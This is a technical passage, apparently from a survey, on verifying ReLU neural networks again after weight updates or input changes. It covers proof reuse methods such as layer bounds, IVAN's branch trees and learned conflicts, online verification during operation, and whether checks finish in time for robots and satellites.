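The construction in Wurm's theorem uses the weight q in two places, which is normal in a convolutional layer, but a fully connected network uses each weight only once. Nobody yet knows whether the problem is equally hard when each of those weights has its own independent range, or when only one weight is uncertain, as after a single memory fault. The theorem also treats weights as real numbers, whereas a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so anyone can write down and test a harmful setting that the computer could hold.

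### Random noise in the weights

Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that random changes to a network's parameters do not, in general, make exact verification easy. Such changes might have helped because the hard problems in complexity proofs often depend on exact coincidences between numbers, which the irregular weights of a real network might destroy. In linear programming, random changes to the numbers do remove the worst cases for a widely used algorithm.

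In Soltanalian's model, an opponent first chooses a network. Every weight and constant then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005), roughly the size of one update in Wei and Liu's experiment. He proves that no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over this noise for every network the opponent might choose, unless NP lies within BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly by making random choices, with a small chance of error. Most researchers do not believe that BPP includes NP.

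The proof uses the fact that 3SAT remains NP-hard even when either all of a formula's clauses can be true at once or every assignment of true and false values makes at least a tenth of them false. Soltanalian builds a network with one hidden layer whose largest output is a third of the greatest number of clauses that can be true together. For a formula with 600 clauses, the largest output is either 200 or at most 180, and he sets the limit halfway between, at 190.

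The noise would have to shift the outputs by 10 to change the answer, but his bound on the shift averages at most about 5.4, and the chance of a changed answer is below e^−75. A verifier that was fast on noisy networks could therefore quickly tell the two types of formula apart. The hard cases here have a wide margin, unlike those in Wurm's proof.

Soltanalian's verifier is given the weights after the noise has changed them and has to check only that one network. His result is therefore relevant to re-verifying a network after an update, while Wurm's concerns a single proof for a range of weights. Both results are about the worst case and come from recent preprints. Soltanalian states that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

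### Changing the inputs and the weights together

A robot that keeps learning after it moves to a new building has new inputs and new weights at the same time, so separate proofs for each do not cover it. The table gives the small network's largest output for the input set [−2, b].

| | b = 2 | b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| a = 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 |

Each change alone stays within the limit of 3, but together they give 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. The new inputs add 0.5 to the original maximum of 2 and the new weight adds 1, which together exceed the margin of 1. The remaining 0.25 comes from the increase in a multiplying the added part of the input range.

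When inputs and weights both change, the requirement holds as long as a·b is at most 3. If b is 2.5, a can rise only to 1.2, and an interval network proves this in one line, since [1, 1.2] · [0, 2.5] = [0, 3]. To get such a proof before deployment, the engineers must divide the margin between new inputs and new weights without having seen either.

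## Reusing the old proof after a change

A manufacturer that retrains a network can keep the old version in service, still covered by its certificate, until it has verified the new one. A slow proof then only delays the release. New inputs leave less time because the deployed network may already be receiving them. In both cases, the new problem closely resembles one the engineers have already solved. *Proof reuse* means using parts of the earlier proof to shorten the new one. It requires a verifier that stores its intermediate results, since the answer "proved" alone contains nothing to reuse.

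### Bounds for each layer

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes three results that engineers can store and reuse: bounds on the values in each layer, a Lipschitz constant, and a simplified network.

The layer bounds are sets S₁, …, S_n, one per layer. In the old proof, the first layer maps every input in X into S₁, each later layer maps S_i into S_{i+1}, and S_n lies inside the acceptable set Y. Any value in S₂ therefore leads to an acceptable output, whichever input produced it. If the input set grows, the engineers only have to show that the first two layers map the enlarged set into S₂, and the rest of the old proof still applies.

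Repeating the old calculation rarely shows this, because a larger input set usually gives larger bounds. A more precise method can succeed if the old bounds were loose. In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer has three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂), n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A neuron in the second layer combines them:

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

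Interval arithmetic gives [0, 3] for n₁ and n₂ and [0, 2] for n₃, so n₄ is at most 2·3 + 2·3 − 0 = 12. The old proof therefore stores the range [0, 12] for n₄. Now suppose both inputs may reach 1.1. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 3.1 for n₁ and n₂ and 12.4 for n₄, which is outside the stored range.

However, n₁ reaches 3.1 only at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −1, while n₂ reaches it only at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. An exact method, which translates the four ReLUs into an optimisation problem, finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2. This is less than 12, so the old proof covers the enlarged input set as long as the other neurons in the second layer also stay within their stored ranges. The exact method only has to analyse the first two layers, however many follow.

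If the values leave S₂, the engineers can compute new bounds for each following layer in turn, stopping as soon as the bounds fit inside the old set for that layer.

A change of weights may alter every layer, so each one has to be checked. The new version of layer i + 1 has to map S_i into S_{i+1}, and the last layer has to map S_{n−1} into Y. These checks are independent, so several computers can run them at the same time. The engineers can also check several layers together. In a six-layer network, they might show that the first two layers map X into S₂, the next two map S₂ into S₄, and the last two map S₄ into Y. Each check is then harder, but a precise method can remove more looseness.

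Tight stored bounds leave little room for an update. In the version of the small network with a first-layer weight w, f(x) = a·ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−x), and inputs between 0 and 2, the first neuron's range is [0, 2] when w = 1. If an update raises w to 1.1, the range becomes [0, 2.2], which exceeds the stored range, so the check fails even though the largest output is 2.2 and the limit is 3.

The engineers could have stored the wider range [0, 2.5], which still proves the requirement when a = 1. The first layer would pass its check for any w up to 1.25, and the last layer would pass for any a up to 1.2. But engineers who store wider ranges have to divide the proof's margin among the layers before they know which layers will change.

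### Lipschitz constants and simplified networks

With a stored Lipschitz constant L, engineers can extend the old proof to new inputs within m/L of the old input set X, where m is the margin, without analyzing the network again. In an example by Cheng and Yan, the margin is 2 and the constant is 100, so the old proof covers every new input within 0.02 of an old one. However, the constant applies to the old function, so engineers would need a new one after the weights change.

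The third stored result is a simplified network f̂ whose outputs on X include every output of the original. If all outputs of f̂ are acceptable, so are those of the original network. For the small network on [−2, 2], one possible choice is

f̂(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x),

which has one hidden neuron instead of two and produces every value from 0 to 3. The small network's outputs lie in [0, 2] when a = 1 and in [0, 2.8] when a = 1.4. Both ranges are part of [0, 3], so a single proof about f̂ covers the network before and after the update.

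For a large network, someone still has to prove that the outputs of f̂ include those of the updated network. The method saves time only if this proof is easier than verifying the updated network directly. Cheng and Yan's experiment tested only the layer bounds.

### A test on a small vehicle

Cheng and Yan used a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track by camera. Its network took a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returned a single number that determined the point the car should steer towards. Existing verifiers could not handle the whole network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutional ones.

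To obtain an input set, they ran the training images through the convolutional layers, recorded the smallest and largest output values, and added a buffer. They then drove the car around the track and enlarged the set whenever a camera image produced a value outside these ranges. To obtain changed weights, they fine-tuned the network several times in succession without altering the convolutional layers. The table gives the time for the new proof as a share of the original proof's time.

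| Change | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged input set | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Changed weights | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

Enlarged input sets took less time to check than changed weights because Cheng and Yan had divided the network into two parts and could stop once the first part's values fitted the stored bounds. With changed weights, they had to check both parts. These checks ran in parallel and the table counts only the slower one, so the total computation may have been up to twice the reported figure, or as much as 75% of the original time in the first case. Cheng and Yan explain that the original proof in that case was quick, which left less time to save.

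The requirement held in all four cases, so the test does not show how often stored bounds fail after an update. The certificate also covers a camera image only if the convolutional layers' outputs for it lie within the recorded ranges. Updating those layers would change the outputs for every image, so the engineers would have to record the ranges again.

### Starting from the old case splits

Layer bounds come from a single pass through the network, but many proofs need branch and bound. Ugare and colleagues' verifier, IVAN, reuses the record of the splits. This record is a tree whose root is the whole problem, and each split adds two branches. In the earlier example with four ReLUs, the original proof took four splits and nine bound computations, and the tree's five leaves are the cases that passed.

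Suppose an update changes the weights slightly. A proof from scratch would again take nine bound computations, but four of them would only confirm that the larger cases still need to be split. IVAN can skip those four and start with the five leaves. If all the leaves pass with the new weights, the proof is complete after five computations.

IVAN can also shorten the tree. For each split in the old proof, it measures how much the lower bound improved in each of the two new cases and takes the smaller improvement as the split's value. A split that improved the bound in only one case therefore gets a low value. In the example, the first split had a low value, so IVAN removes it and keeps only the branch below it whose bound had changed least. The remaining tree has three leaves. All three pass with the new weights, so the updated network needs three bound computations instead of nine.

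If a leaf does not pass, IVAN splits it further. To choose the next ReLU to split, IVAN combines the verifier's usual estimate for each ReLU with the average improvement from splitting on that ReLU in the old proof.

Reusing the old tree cannot cause a false proof. Whatever the weights are, the number entering a ReLU is either negative or at least zero, so the leaves of any such tree together cover every input. IVAN also recomputes the bound for every leaf with the new weights. If the tree suits the updated network badly, the proof takes longer but is still sound.

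Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. The mean speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The largest was 43 times, for a digit problem. IVAN cut the recorded tree for that problem from 345 nodes to 28 and then solved it in 1.73 seconds, compared with 75.54 seconds from scratch. Most problems for the same network gained little, and 83 of them had a speed-up below 1.2 times, but those 83 were easy enough for IVAN to solve in about 16 seconds in total.

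Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 8 bits, and the speed-ups were larger. Across the five image classifiers, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.87 to 4.43 times at 16 bits and from 1.25 to 2.02 times at 8 bits.

These speedups are modest compared with the growth of the problem. If each additional neuron that needs a split doubles the number of cases, a verifier that runs 2.4 times faster can handle about one more such neuron in the same time, and one that runs 43 times faster can handle five or six more. The comparison for the image classifiers used a verifier that bounds each case with linear programs on CPUs. It does not show how much time IVAN's trees would save in α,β-CROWN, which computes its bounds on GPUs.

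### How far the weights can move

Ugare and colleagues also prove a bound on the weight changes for which the old tree is certain to suffice. It applies when only the last layer changes. Let m be the smallest margin in any leaf, c the norm of the coefficients with which the requirement combines the outputs, and η the largest norm of any vector that can enter the last layer. The tree still proves the requirement if the size of the change to the last weight matrix is at most

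m / (c · η).

For the small network, the margin is 1. The requirement uses the single output with coefficient 1, and the largest vector entering the last layer has norm 2. The bound is therefore 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, which again allows a to rise to 1.5.

Within this bound, the engineers don't need to run IVAN, because the theorem proves that the new weights meet the requirement. They only need to measure the update and know the margin. IVAN is useful for updates that are larger or affect several layers, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Rounding changes several layers of the networks in the experiments, so only measurements support their speed-ups.

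The theorem does not cover how quickly the tree becomes less useful as the weights move further. To measure this, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes caused by common compression methods. The table gives IVAN's average speed-up over 100 problems per network, and a value below 1 means IVAN was slower than a proof from scratch.

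| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10%, reusing the old proof slowed verification for four of the five networks. In the worst cases, it took about 1.75 times as long as starting from scratch, because IVAN began with splits that no longer helped and then had to add more.

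### Checking the most suspicious cases first

An old tree also shows where the network came closest to violating the requirement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, use this information in a verifier called Olive, which prioritizes cases that were deep in the old tree and had a low bound. A low bound suggests that a violation may be near. In a deep case, it is less likely to be an artefact of over-approximation because many ReLUs are already fixed.

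One version of Olive always checks the case that seems most likely to contain a counterexample next. Another sometimes checks less likely cases, in case the update has changed the network so much that the old order is misleading. In a worked example on the Olive project's website, Olive finds a real counterexample in the first case it checks, while IVAN finds it on its third attempt.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 networks altered by pruning or quantization. It was clearly faster than IVAN when the requirement was false, and about equally fast when it was true. This is expected, because the search can stop at the first counterexample to a false requirement. A proof has to cover every case, so the order of the cases matters much less.

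*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar idea when the old network already had a counterexample. The verifier first checks the case that contained it, which is defined by which ReLUs are active and inactive. In the paper's example, the verifier quickly finds a counterexample for the modified network in that case. If the case has no counterexample, the verifier tries to reuse its earlier proofs of other cases. This order suits engineers who have just repaired a network, because they first want to know whether the repair removed the known fault. The gain again depends on the size of the modification.

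All these methods assume that the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of incremental verification. Pruning that sets individual weights to zero meets the condition, but pruning that removes whole neurons changes the architecture, so the old tree may contain splits on neurons that no longer exist.

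### Reusing learned conflicts

IVAN rechecks every leaf, even those whose bounds have hardly changed. A verifier could save more time by reusing some of its old conclusions without rechecking them, but only if they are still true. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) shows when this is safe.

A *conflict* is a combination of active and inactive ReLUs that no counterexample can have. Whenever the verifier proves that a case contains no counterexample, it stores the combination that defines the case. In the next problem, a program for solving logical formulas compares the current case with the stored conflicts. If the case includes a complete conflict, the verifier drops it without further work. If the case matches a conflict except for one undecided ReLU, that ReLU must be in the opposite state from the one in the conflict, and the verifier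 can fix it without a split.

Elsaleh and colleagues prove that conflicts carry over to a new problem if the network is the same and the new sets of inputs and harmful outputs each lie inside the old ones. If the new problem had a counterexample with a combination that a conflict forbids, the same input would be a counterexample to the old problem with that combination, contradicting the old result.

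The small network shows why the conditions matter. For a = 1 and X = [−2, 2], the verifier proves that no input with an active first neuron gives an output above 3, and stores this as a conflict. If the input set shrinks to [−1, 1], the conflict is still correct. If a rises to 1.6, the input x = 2 activates the first neuron and gives an output of 3.2. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip the case that contains this counterexample, check only the other case, and wrongly report the requirement as proved. The same would happen if a stayed at 1 and X grew to [−2, 3.5], since f(3.5) = 3.5.

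Cheng and Yan describe a related problem with optimisation solvers, which speed up their search by adding constraints called cuts. These cuts are valid for the old input set but may exclude real solutions when the set grows.

Conflict reuse therefore helps with a series of ever narrower problems on one network. Elsaleh and colleagues tested three such series. In the first, they searched for the largest neighbourhood in which a digit classifier's decision stays the same. The verifier tries larger and smaller radii in turn and can pass conflicts only from a larger radius to a smaller one. Reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The verifier finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, up from 160.

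The second series came from certifying a controller for docking a spacecraft. If the verifier ran out of time on an input set, it split the set in two and tried both parts, keeping all conflicts from the unfinished attempt. The average time for 491 problems fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a factor of 1.92. The gain was very small in the third series, a search for the pixels that determine a traffic-sign classifier's decision. The final explanations averaged 844 features instead of 849.

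After deployment, the method applies if the system's operating range narrows, for example because a robot moves from a whole warehouse to one aisle. It could also help engineers who first try to verify a very large input set and fail, since each conflict found in that attempt holds for every smaller set inside it.

### When reuse costs more than it saves

Storing, searching and comparing old results takes time as well. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) measure when *templates*, which resemble the layer bounds of Cheng and Yan, save more time than they take. To make a template, the verifier takes the range of values at some layer k and widens it as far as it can while still proving the remaining layers safe. For a new problem on the same network, it computes bounds only up to layer k, and if they fit inside the template, the proof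 is complete.

Let L be the number of layers, ρ the share of problems that fit a template, and c the cost of making and searching the templates as a share of the time without them. If every layer takes equally long, the speed-up is

1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L).

For example, in a network with eight layers and c = 0.1, the speed-up is 1.38 if half of the problems fit a template at layer 2. If only a tenth fit, it is 0.98, a slight slowdown. A match at layer 6 saves only the work on the last two layers, so the speed-up is just 1.14 even if 90% of the problems match. Das and colleagues found that matches are more common in later layers, where there is less work left to skip.

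The matching rate also depends on how similar the problems are. A template that covers many problems has to be wide enough to contain all of them, so any neuron that is unstable in one problem is also unstable in the template. If different problems make different neurons unstable, a wide template has so many unstable neurons that the verifier can no longer prove it safe.

Das and colleagues tested this on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They tried to prove that arbitrary changes to any three pixels leave the decision unchanged, which required checking up to 75,000 related problems per image. On some networks, an earlier method that always uses templates at the same layers ran up to 1.91 times faster than a verifier without templates, but on others it ran 1% to 14% slower. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, no problem matched a template.

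FastCert first tests templates on a sample of 200 problems per image, then selects where to use them, if anywhere. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the earlier method. Where templates did not help, it was only 1.6% slower on average than a verifier that never uses them.

The experiment varied the inputs and kept the weights fixed. A template at layer k also remains valid after an update that changes only the layers up to k, because the proof behind it concerns only the layers after k. Fine-tuning often changes only the last layers instead. The stored bounds for the earlier layers are then still correct, so engineers have to verify only the changed layers.

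### When the whole proof has to be redone

Sometimes little or none of the old proof can be reused. Cheng and Yan explain that, in the worst case for layer bounds, the new values fall outside the stored ranges in the first layer and every later one, so the engineers may have to verify the whole network again. A network with a new architecture has no ReLUs that correspond to those in an old tree.

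Retraining from another random start keeps the architecture the same, so IVAN can still use the old tree. But a neuron that was worth splitting in the old network may have an entirely different role in the new one. If so, the old tree is little better than a random list of splits, and the results for 10% weight changes suggest that verifying the new network from scratch would be faster.

A failed attempt at reuse, like any other "unknown" result, does not show that the network violates the requirement. Engineers can try a more precise method, add splits or start again, any of which may still produce a proof.

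Proof reuse cannot prove a requirement that has become false. For the small network with a = 1.6, IVAN would start with the two old cases, compute a bound of 3.2 for positive inputs and find the counterexample x = 2 almost immediately. This would save time, but the updated network would still need a repair, which would change the weights again and require its own proof.

Until that proof is finished, the manufacturer can keep using the old version with a = 1, whose certificate still holds on [−2, 2]. This doesn't work if the violation comes from new inputs. When X grows to [−2, 3.5], the old version itself outputs 3.5 at the upper end, so the engineers have to keep the system away from the inputs that cause violations until they repair the network.

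## Verifying again at every time step

When each camera frame brings a new input set, or the network learns continuously, engineers cannot fall back on an old version and wait for a new proof. *Online verification* proves the property again during operation, for the current inputs and weights. As Wei and Liu define it, the verifier has to prove only

f^t(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t)

at each time t, before the system uses the output.

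A system can pass every one of these checks even if it fails the offline condition, which covers all future inputs at once. The small network failed the offline condition in the example with different limits in June and December. The online verifier checks each month's requirement in that month, and both proofs succeed.

A verifier can still be needed after the input arrives at time t, because the measured input may differ from the true one and the result may have to hold until the next check. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026), for example, represents a robot's state as a box around the estimated state, to allow for sensor errors and disturbances. If X(t) contained only the measured input, running the network once and comparing its output with Y(t) would be a complete proof.

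### Carrying a proof from one step to the next

The simplest procedure is to run branch and bound from scratch at every step. Wei and Liu save time by using the similarity between successive problems, and the small network can illustrate each of their techniques.

Suppose the input set moves from [−2, 2] to [−1.9, 2.1], with the limit still at 3. The verifier keeps the old cut at zero, so the new pieces are [−1.9, 0] and [0, 2.1]. The left piece lies inside one that the old proof covered, so it needs no calculation if the weights are the same. The right piece needs one bound computation, which gives 2.1. A proof from scratch would take three, one for the whole set and one for each half. If the weights had changed instead, both pieces would need new bounds, as the leaves of IVAN's tree do. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies IVAN's idea to a series of robustness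 problems on one network.

A verifier can also prove the requirement on a larger input set than the current step needs, then reuse that proof at later steps. Suppose the input set moves to the right by 0.1 per step. At step 0, the verifier proves the requirement on [−2, 2.5] instead of [−2, 2]. Through step 5, it then only has to check that the current set lies inside the larger one. At step 6, the set reaches 2.6, so the verifier needs a new proof. A proof on [−1.4, 3] lasts through step 10, when the largest output equals the limit, so two proofs cover eleven steps. At step 11, the set includes the input 3.1, whose output violates the requirement.

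With this method, the engineers have to choose the extra room before the proof, but a Lipschitz constant L lets them calculate it afterwards from the margin the proof leaves. The proof on [−2, 2] has a margin of 1, so with L = 1 it covers a shift of up to 1, or ten steps. With the looser constant L = 3, it covers only three steps.

An interval network gives the same kind of tolerance for weight changes. If the weight a starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 per step, a proof for every a in [1, 1.4] lasts 20 steps. Wide ranges loosen the bounds, so the verifier has to renew the proof from time to time with ranges around the current weights.

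If only the last layer changes, the verifier can store and reuse the ranges of the values that enter it. On the piece [0, 2], the two hidden neurons of the small network have the ranges [0, 2] and [0, 0]. When a rises to 1.2, the verifier only has to compute the new output range, 1.2 · [0, 2] = [0, 2.4]. In a larger network, this avoids most of the arithmetic, because a matrix between two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 10,000 weights, while a last layer with nine outputs has 900. The stored ranges hold only for the input set that produced them, so the verifier has to recompute them when new inputs fall outside that set.

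### Predicting a person's movements

Wei and Liu tested these devices on their four-layer motion-prediction network. The verifier used 250 branches, or pieces of the input set. The table gives the average time per check over 100 steps.

| What changes | From scratch | With the devices | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 11.2 s | 0.95 s | 12 times |
| Weights | 11.6 s | 0.43 s | 27 times |
| Last layer only | 11.4 s | 0.12 s | 95 times |

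These gains are much larger than IVAN's average of 2.4 times for image classifiers. One likely reason is that successive problems were more alike, since no weight changed by more than about 0.0005 per step. IVAN was used for a single, larger change, such as rounding every weight to 8 bits.

Changing only the last layer is a realistic way to adapt a network. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* to predict the motion of a person assembling a desktop computer with a robot. A Kinect depth camera recorded the position of the person's right wrist about 20 times per second. The network used the last three positions to predict the next three, up to about 0.15 seconds ahead. During operation, only the last layer's 369 parameters adapted to the person. Cheng and colleagues report more accurate predictions than with a method that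 adapts every layer. Their design happens to suit online verification, because the stored ranges for the earlier layers remain valid after each update.

This type of predictor receives a new wrist position and new weights at every frame, but the table treats each kind of change separately. Engineers could keep the last-layer saving by verifying one fixed input set that contains every position the wrist can reach. That set would be much larger than a neighbourhood of the current position and therefore harder to verify.

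### Coverage rate

Two hundred and fifty pieces may be too few to decide the property everywhere in X(t), so Wei and Liu report a *coverage rate*, the share of the input set on which the verifier has proved the property. A verifier can finish sooner by leaving more of the set undecided, but the tolerance for weight changes lowered the coverage rate only from 93.67% to 93.14%.

A rate of 93.67% does not prove the property f^t(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t), which must hold for every input in the set. Any of the undecided pieces may contain a violation. The rate is also not the probability that an output is acceptable, because the true input may be more likely to lie in some parts of the set than in others.

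The undecided part can span much of every input's range even when its volume is small. For a network with nine inputs, like the wrist predictor, a single box with 6.33% of the input set's volume can span almost 74% of each input's range, because 0.736⁹ ≈ 0.063.

Partial coverage is still useful during operation if the verifier records which pieces it has proved. If every input that is possible given the measurement error lies within proved pieces, the output is guaranteed to be acceptable at that step. If some of those inputs fall in an undecided piece, the system has no proof for that step, even if coverage is 99%.

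### Whether the proof arrives in time

The Kinect camera delivers a new position every 0.05 seconds. A check that takes 0.95 seconds therefore lasts 19 frames, one that takes 0.43 seconds lasts about nine, and even the last-layer check lasts more than two. Since the prediction covers only the next 0.15 seconds, the 0.95-second check finishes 0.8 seconds after the predicted movement has ended. The last-layer check would finish 0.03 seconds before the movement ends, leaving the robot hardly any time to react.

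Some steps can also take far longer than the average. In the example with the moving input set, the verifier did almost all of its work at steps 0 and 6. If a controller has a fixed deadline, even the slowest check must meet it.

Verifying an image classifier takes even longer. In another test, Wei and Liu verified a classifier on an image that gradually darkened, and the checks for the changing input still took 36.9 seconds. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 1,100 images, and a car at 20 miles per hour travels 330 metres. Wei and Liu could not test two of their techniques because the network was not robust. Techniques that tolerate change need a network that meets its requirement with some margin, and this one already violated it.

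Engineers can start each check early so that the system never has to wait for a proof. If every check takes T seconds, one that starts at time s produces a proof at s + T. That proof must hold until the next check, which starts at s + T, finishes at s + 2T. Each proof must therefore cover all the inputs and weights that may occur in the 2T seconds after its check starts. For a check of 0.43 seconds, that means 0.86 seconds of change, or about 17 steps of the wrist predictor. Covering more steps requires wider ranges, which can make the check slower.

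### Faster checks from 2025 and 2026

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) turns this timing argument into a theorem. The paper considers a satellite that approaches another one in orbit and must stay within a safe region. A network called a *barrier function* gives each state a number, which must be negative for every dangerous state. As with the network that labels states in the cersyve benchmark, the verifier must also prove that the controller never moves the satellite from a state with a safe number, here zero or more, to a state with a negative one.

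The offline verifier took 50 seconds to prove these conditions over the entire state space for a barrier function with two layers of eight neurons, and 253 seconds for one with four layers of eight. It had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

During operation, the method of Henzinger and colleagues computes a region containing every state the satellite can reach within a chosen time, given its thrust limits. If the region contains no dangerous state, the check is complete. Otherwise, the verifier examines the barrier function only at states in that region where its value is zero. Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time the system needs, for example to stop. If each check covers the next 2ε + h seconds and finishes in less than ε, a positive answer guarantees that the conditions hold for the next h seconds.

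The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when they looked 20 seconds ahead, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. The checks are fast largely because they follow one path instead of covering the whole space. At 100 points per dimension, covering a six-dimensional space takes 100⁶ = 10¹² points, while following a path takes about 100.

This also makes online checks possible when the offline proof fails. Henzinger and colleagues started the satellite from 323 random states, using the barrier function that the offline verifier could not decide. Checking four seconds ahead, the online verifier found violated conditions in only 5 cases, so the function's faulty parts did not matter over most of these short periods. It found violations in 164 cases when checking 20 seconds ahead, because the region of possible states was much larger.

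The theorem requires every check to finish on time, but the published times are averages. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may slow down near the boundary of the safe region, where the verifier has more pieces to examine. Delays are also most dangerous there. The barrier functions had fixed weights and at most 256 hidden neurons. The guarantee also assumes an accurate model of the satellite's motion.

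Other groups use larger parallel computations. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that plans a robot's movements together with a *tube*, a region around the planned path that contains every state the robot may reach under bounded disturbances. When a neural network predicts the robot's motion, the method replaces the network with a linear function near each planned point and uses CROWN to bound the error.

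For the small network near x = 0.5, the linear function is simply x. On the box [−0.5, 1.5], CROWN's upper line for |x| is 0.5x + 0.75. The error is therefore at most

0.5x + 0.75 − x = 0.75 − 0.5x,

which is largest at x = −0.5, where it equals 1. A linear function always reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so finding it is quick and requires no branch and bound.

Fang and colleagues report up to 67 new plans per second, or about 15 milliseconds each, on systems with up to 168 state variables. Some of these systems follow known formulas instead of neural networks, so the fastest figure may not apply to a network. Skipping branch and bound makes the bounds looser, but the planner can compensate by choosing a path along which the error is small, which isn't possible when verifying a fixed controller. Shen and Chou follow a similar approach and also train the networks to have tight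 bounds. They tested it on a real robot that pushes an object and in simulations with up to 72 dimensions.

Most of Fang and colleagues' tests ran on a powerful desktop GPU, and the largest needed a data-centre GPU. Computers that fit inside a robot are slower. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) reports that a different safety calculation, which does not verify neural networks, took 2.4 to 3.5 times as long on an onboard computer as on a desktop-class GPU. If verification slowed by a factor of three, 15 milliseconds would become 45, which would only just fit between two Kinect frames.

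For image classifiers, the quickest option is to do the slow computation before deployment. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes the exact-fraction certifier that Murray later tested for rounding errors. Once the Lipschitz constants are computed, the certifier needs only the network's scores for an image, so each check takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, including reading the scores and printing the result, regardless of the network's size.

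Computing the constants took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A network with fixed weights can reuse its constants for every new camera frame, but any weight update that may increase them requires a new calculation. The method also needs networks trained to have small constants, and the CIFAR-10 classifier classified only 57.7% of the test images correctly.

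### When change is too fast

Filming at a higher frame rate makes successive inputs more alike, but it also leaves less time for each check. What matters is how fast the inputs change per second. If the input set moves at speed v and a proof tolerates a shift of d, the proof lasts d/v seconds. To keep the system covered at all times with checks that take T seconds, it must last at least 2T, so

d ≥ 2·T·v.

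A hand that moves at 1 metre per second would need a tolerance of 1.9 metres if each check took 0.95 seconds. That is longer than a person's arm, so the engineers would effectively be verifying the whole workspace, as in an offline proof. If each check took 15 milliseconds, a tolerance of 3 centimetres would be enough.

Wei and Liu's techniques lose their advantage in the same way. If the small network's input set moved by 1 per step instead of 0.1, a proof with margin 1 and L = 1 would last one step instead of ten. A new proof matters most after a sudden change, such as a switch to a different camera, but the old splits may then be useless and the next check may take as long as one from scratch.

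If a check fails or runs out of time, the system has no proof when it needs an output, so designers must plan a fallback, such as braking. Henzinger and colleagues point out that even a correct warning can come too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region.

### Stable and correct decisions

A requirement such as a speed limit means the same thing for every new input, and an online proof shows that the output respects it. For an unseen image, nobody can supply the correct label in time, so engineers have to define Y(t) as the outputs that leave the network's answer unchanged. The verifier can then prove that the decision is stable even if it is wrong, as with any local robustness proof.

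Test images have known labels, so they can be used to measure how often certified decisions are wrong. Tobler and colleagues certified 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 images as stable, but only 35.95% were both stable and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certified decisions were wrong. For handwritten digits, 95.74% were certified as stable and 95.40% were also correctly classified, so fewer than one certified decision in 200 was wrong. The certifier runs the same test in both cases, and its result does not indicate whether such errors are common or rare. When fog or darkness makes a classifier less accurate, the share of wrong answers among its certified decisions can rise without any check failing.

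The wrist predictor has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues found that its predictions sometimes failed when the wrist suddenly moved fast. A verifier might still prove that small errors in the measured positions would barely change such a prediction. The robot would then rely on a stable but wrong prediction of the person's movement.

Confirming the label of the first video frame would help only a little. If the certified neighbourhoods of two successive frames overlap, the network must give both frames the same label, because any image in the overlap can have only one label. A chain of such frames would prove that the network's answer has not changed since the first frame, but the correct answer may have changed, for example because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. Real video also rarely forms such a chain. With ε = 2/255, two neighbourhoods overlap only if no colour value differs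 by more than four levels between the frames, and the edge of a moving car usually changes some pixels by far more.

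## Limiting the permitted updates in advance

Engineers control the procedure that updates a network's weights, unlike the inputs it receives after deployment. Before deployment, they can therefore prove that the network meets the requirement for every weight setting in a chosen region. If they then force every update to stay inside that region, the system needs no verifier while it runs.

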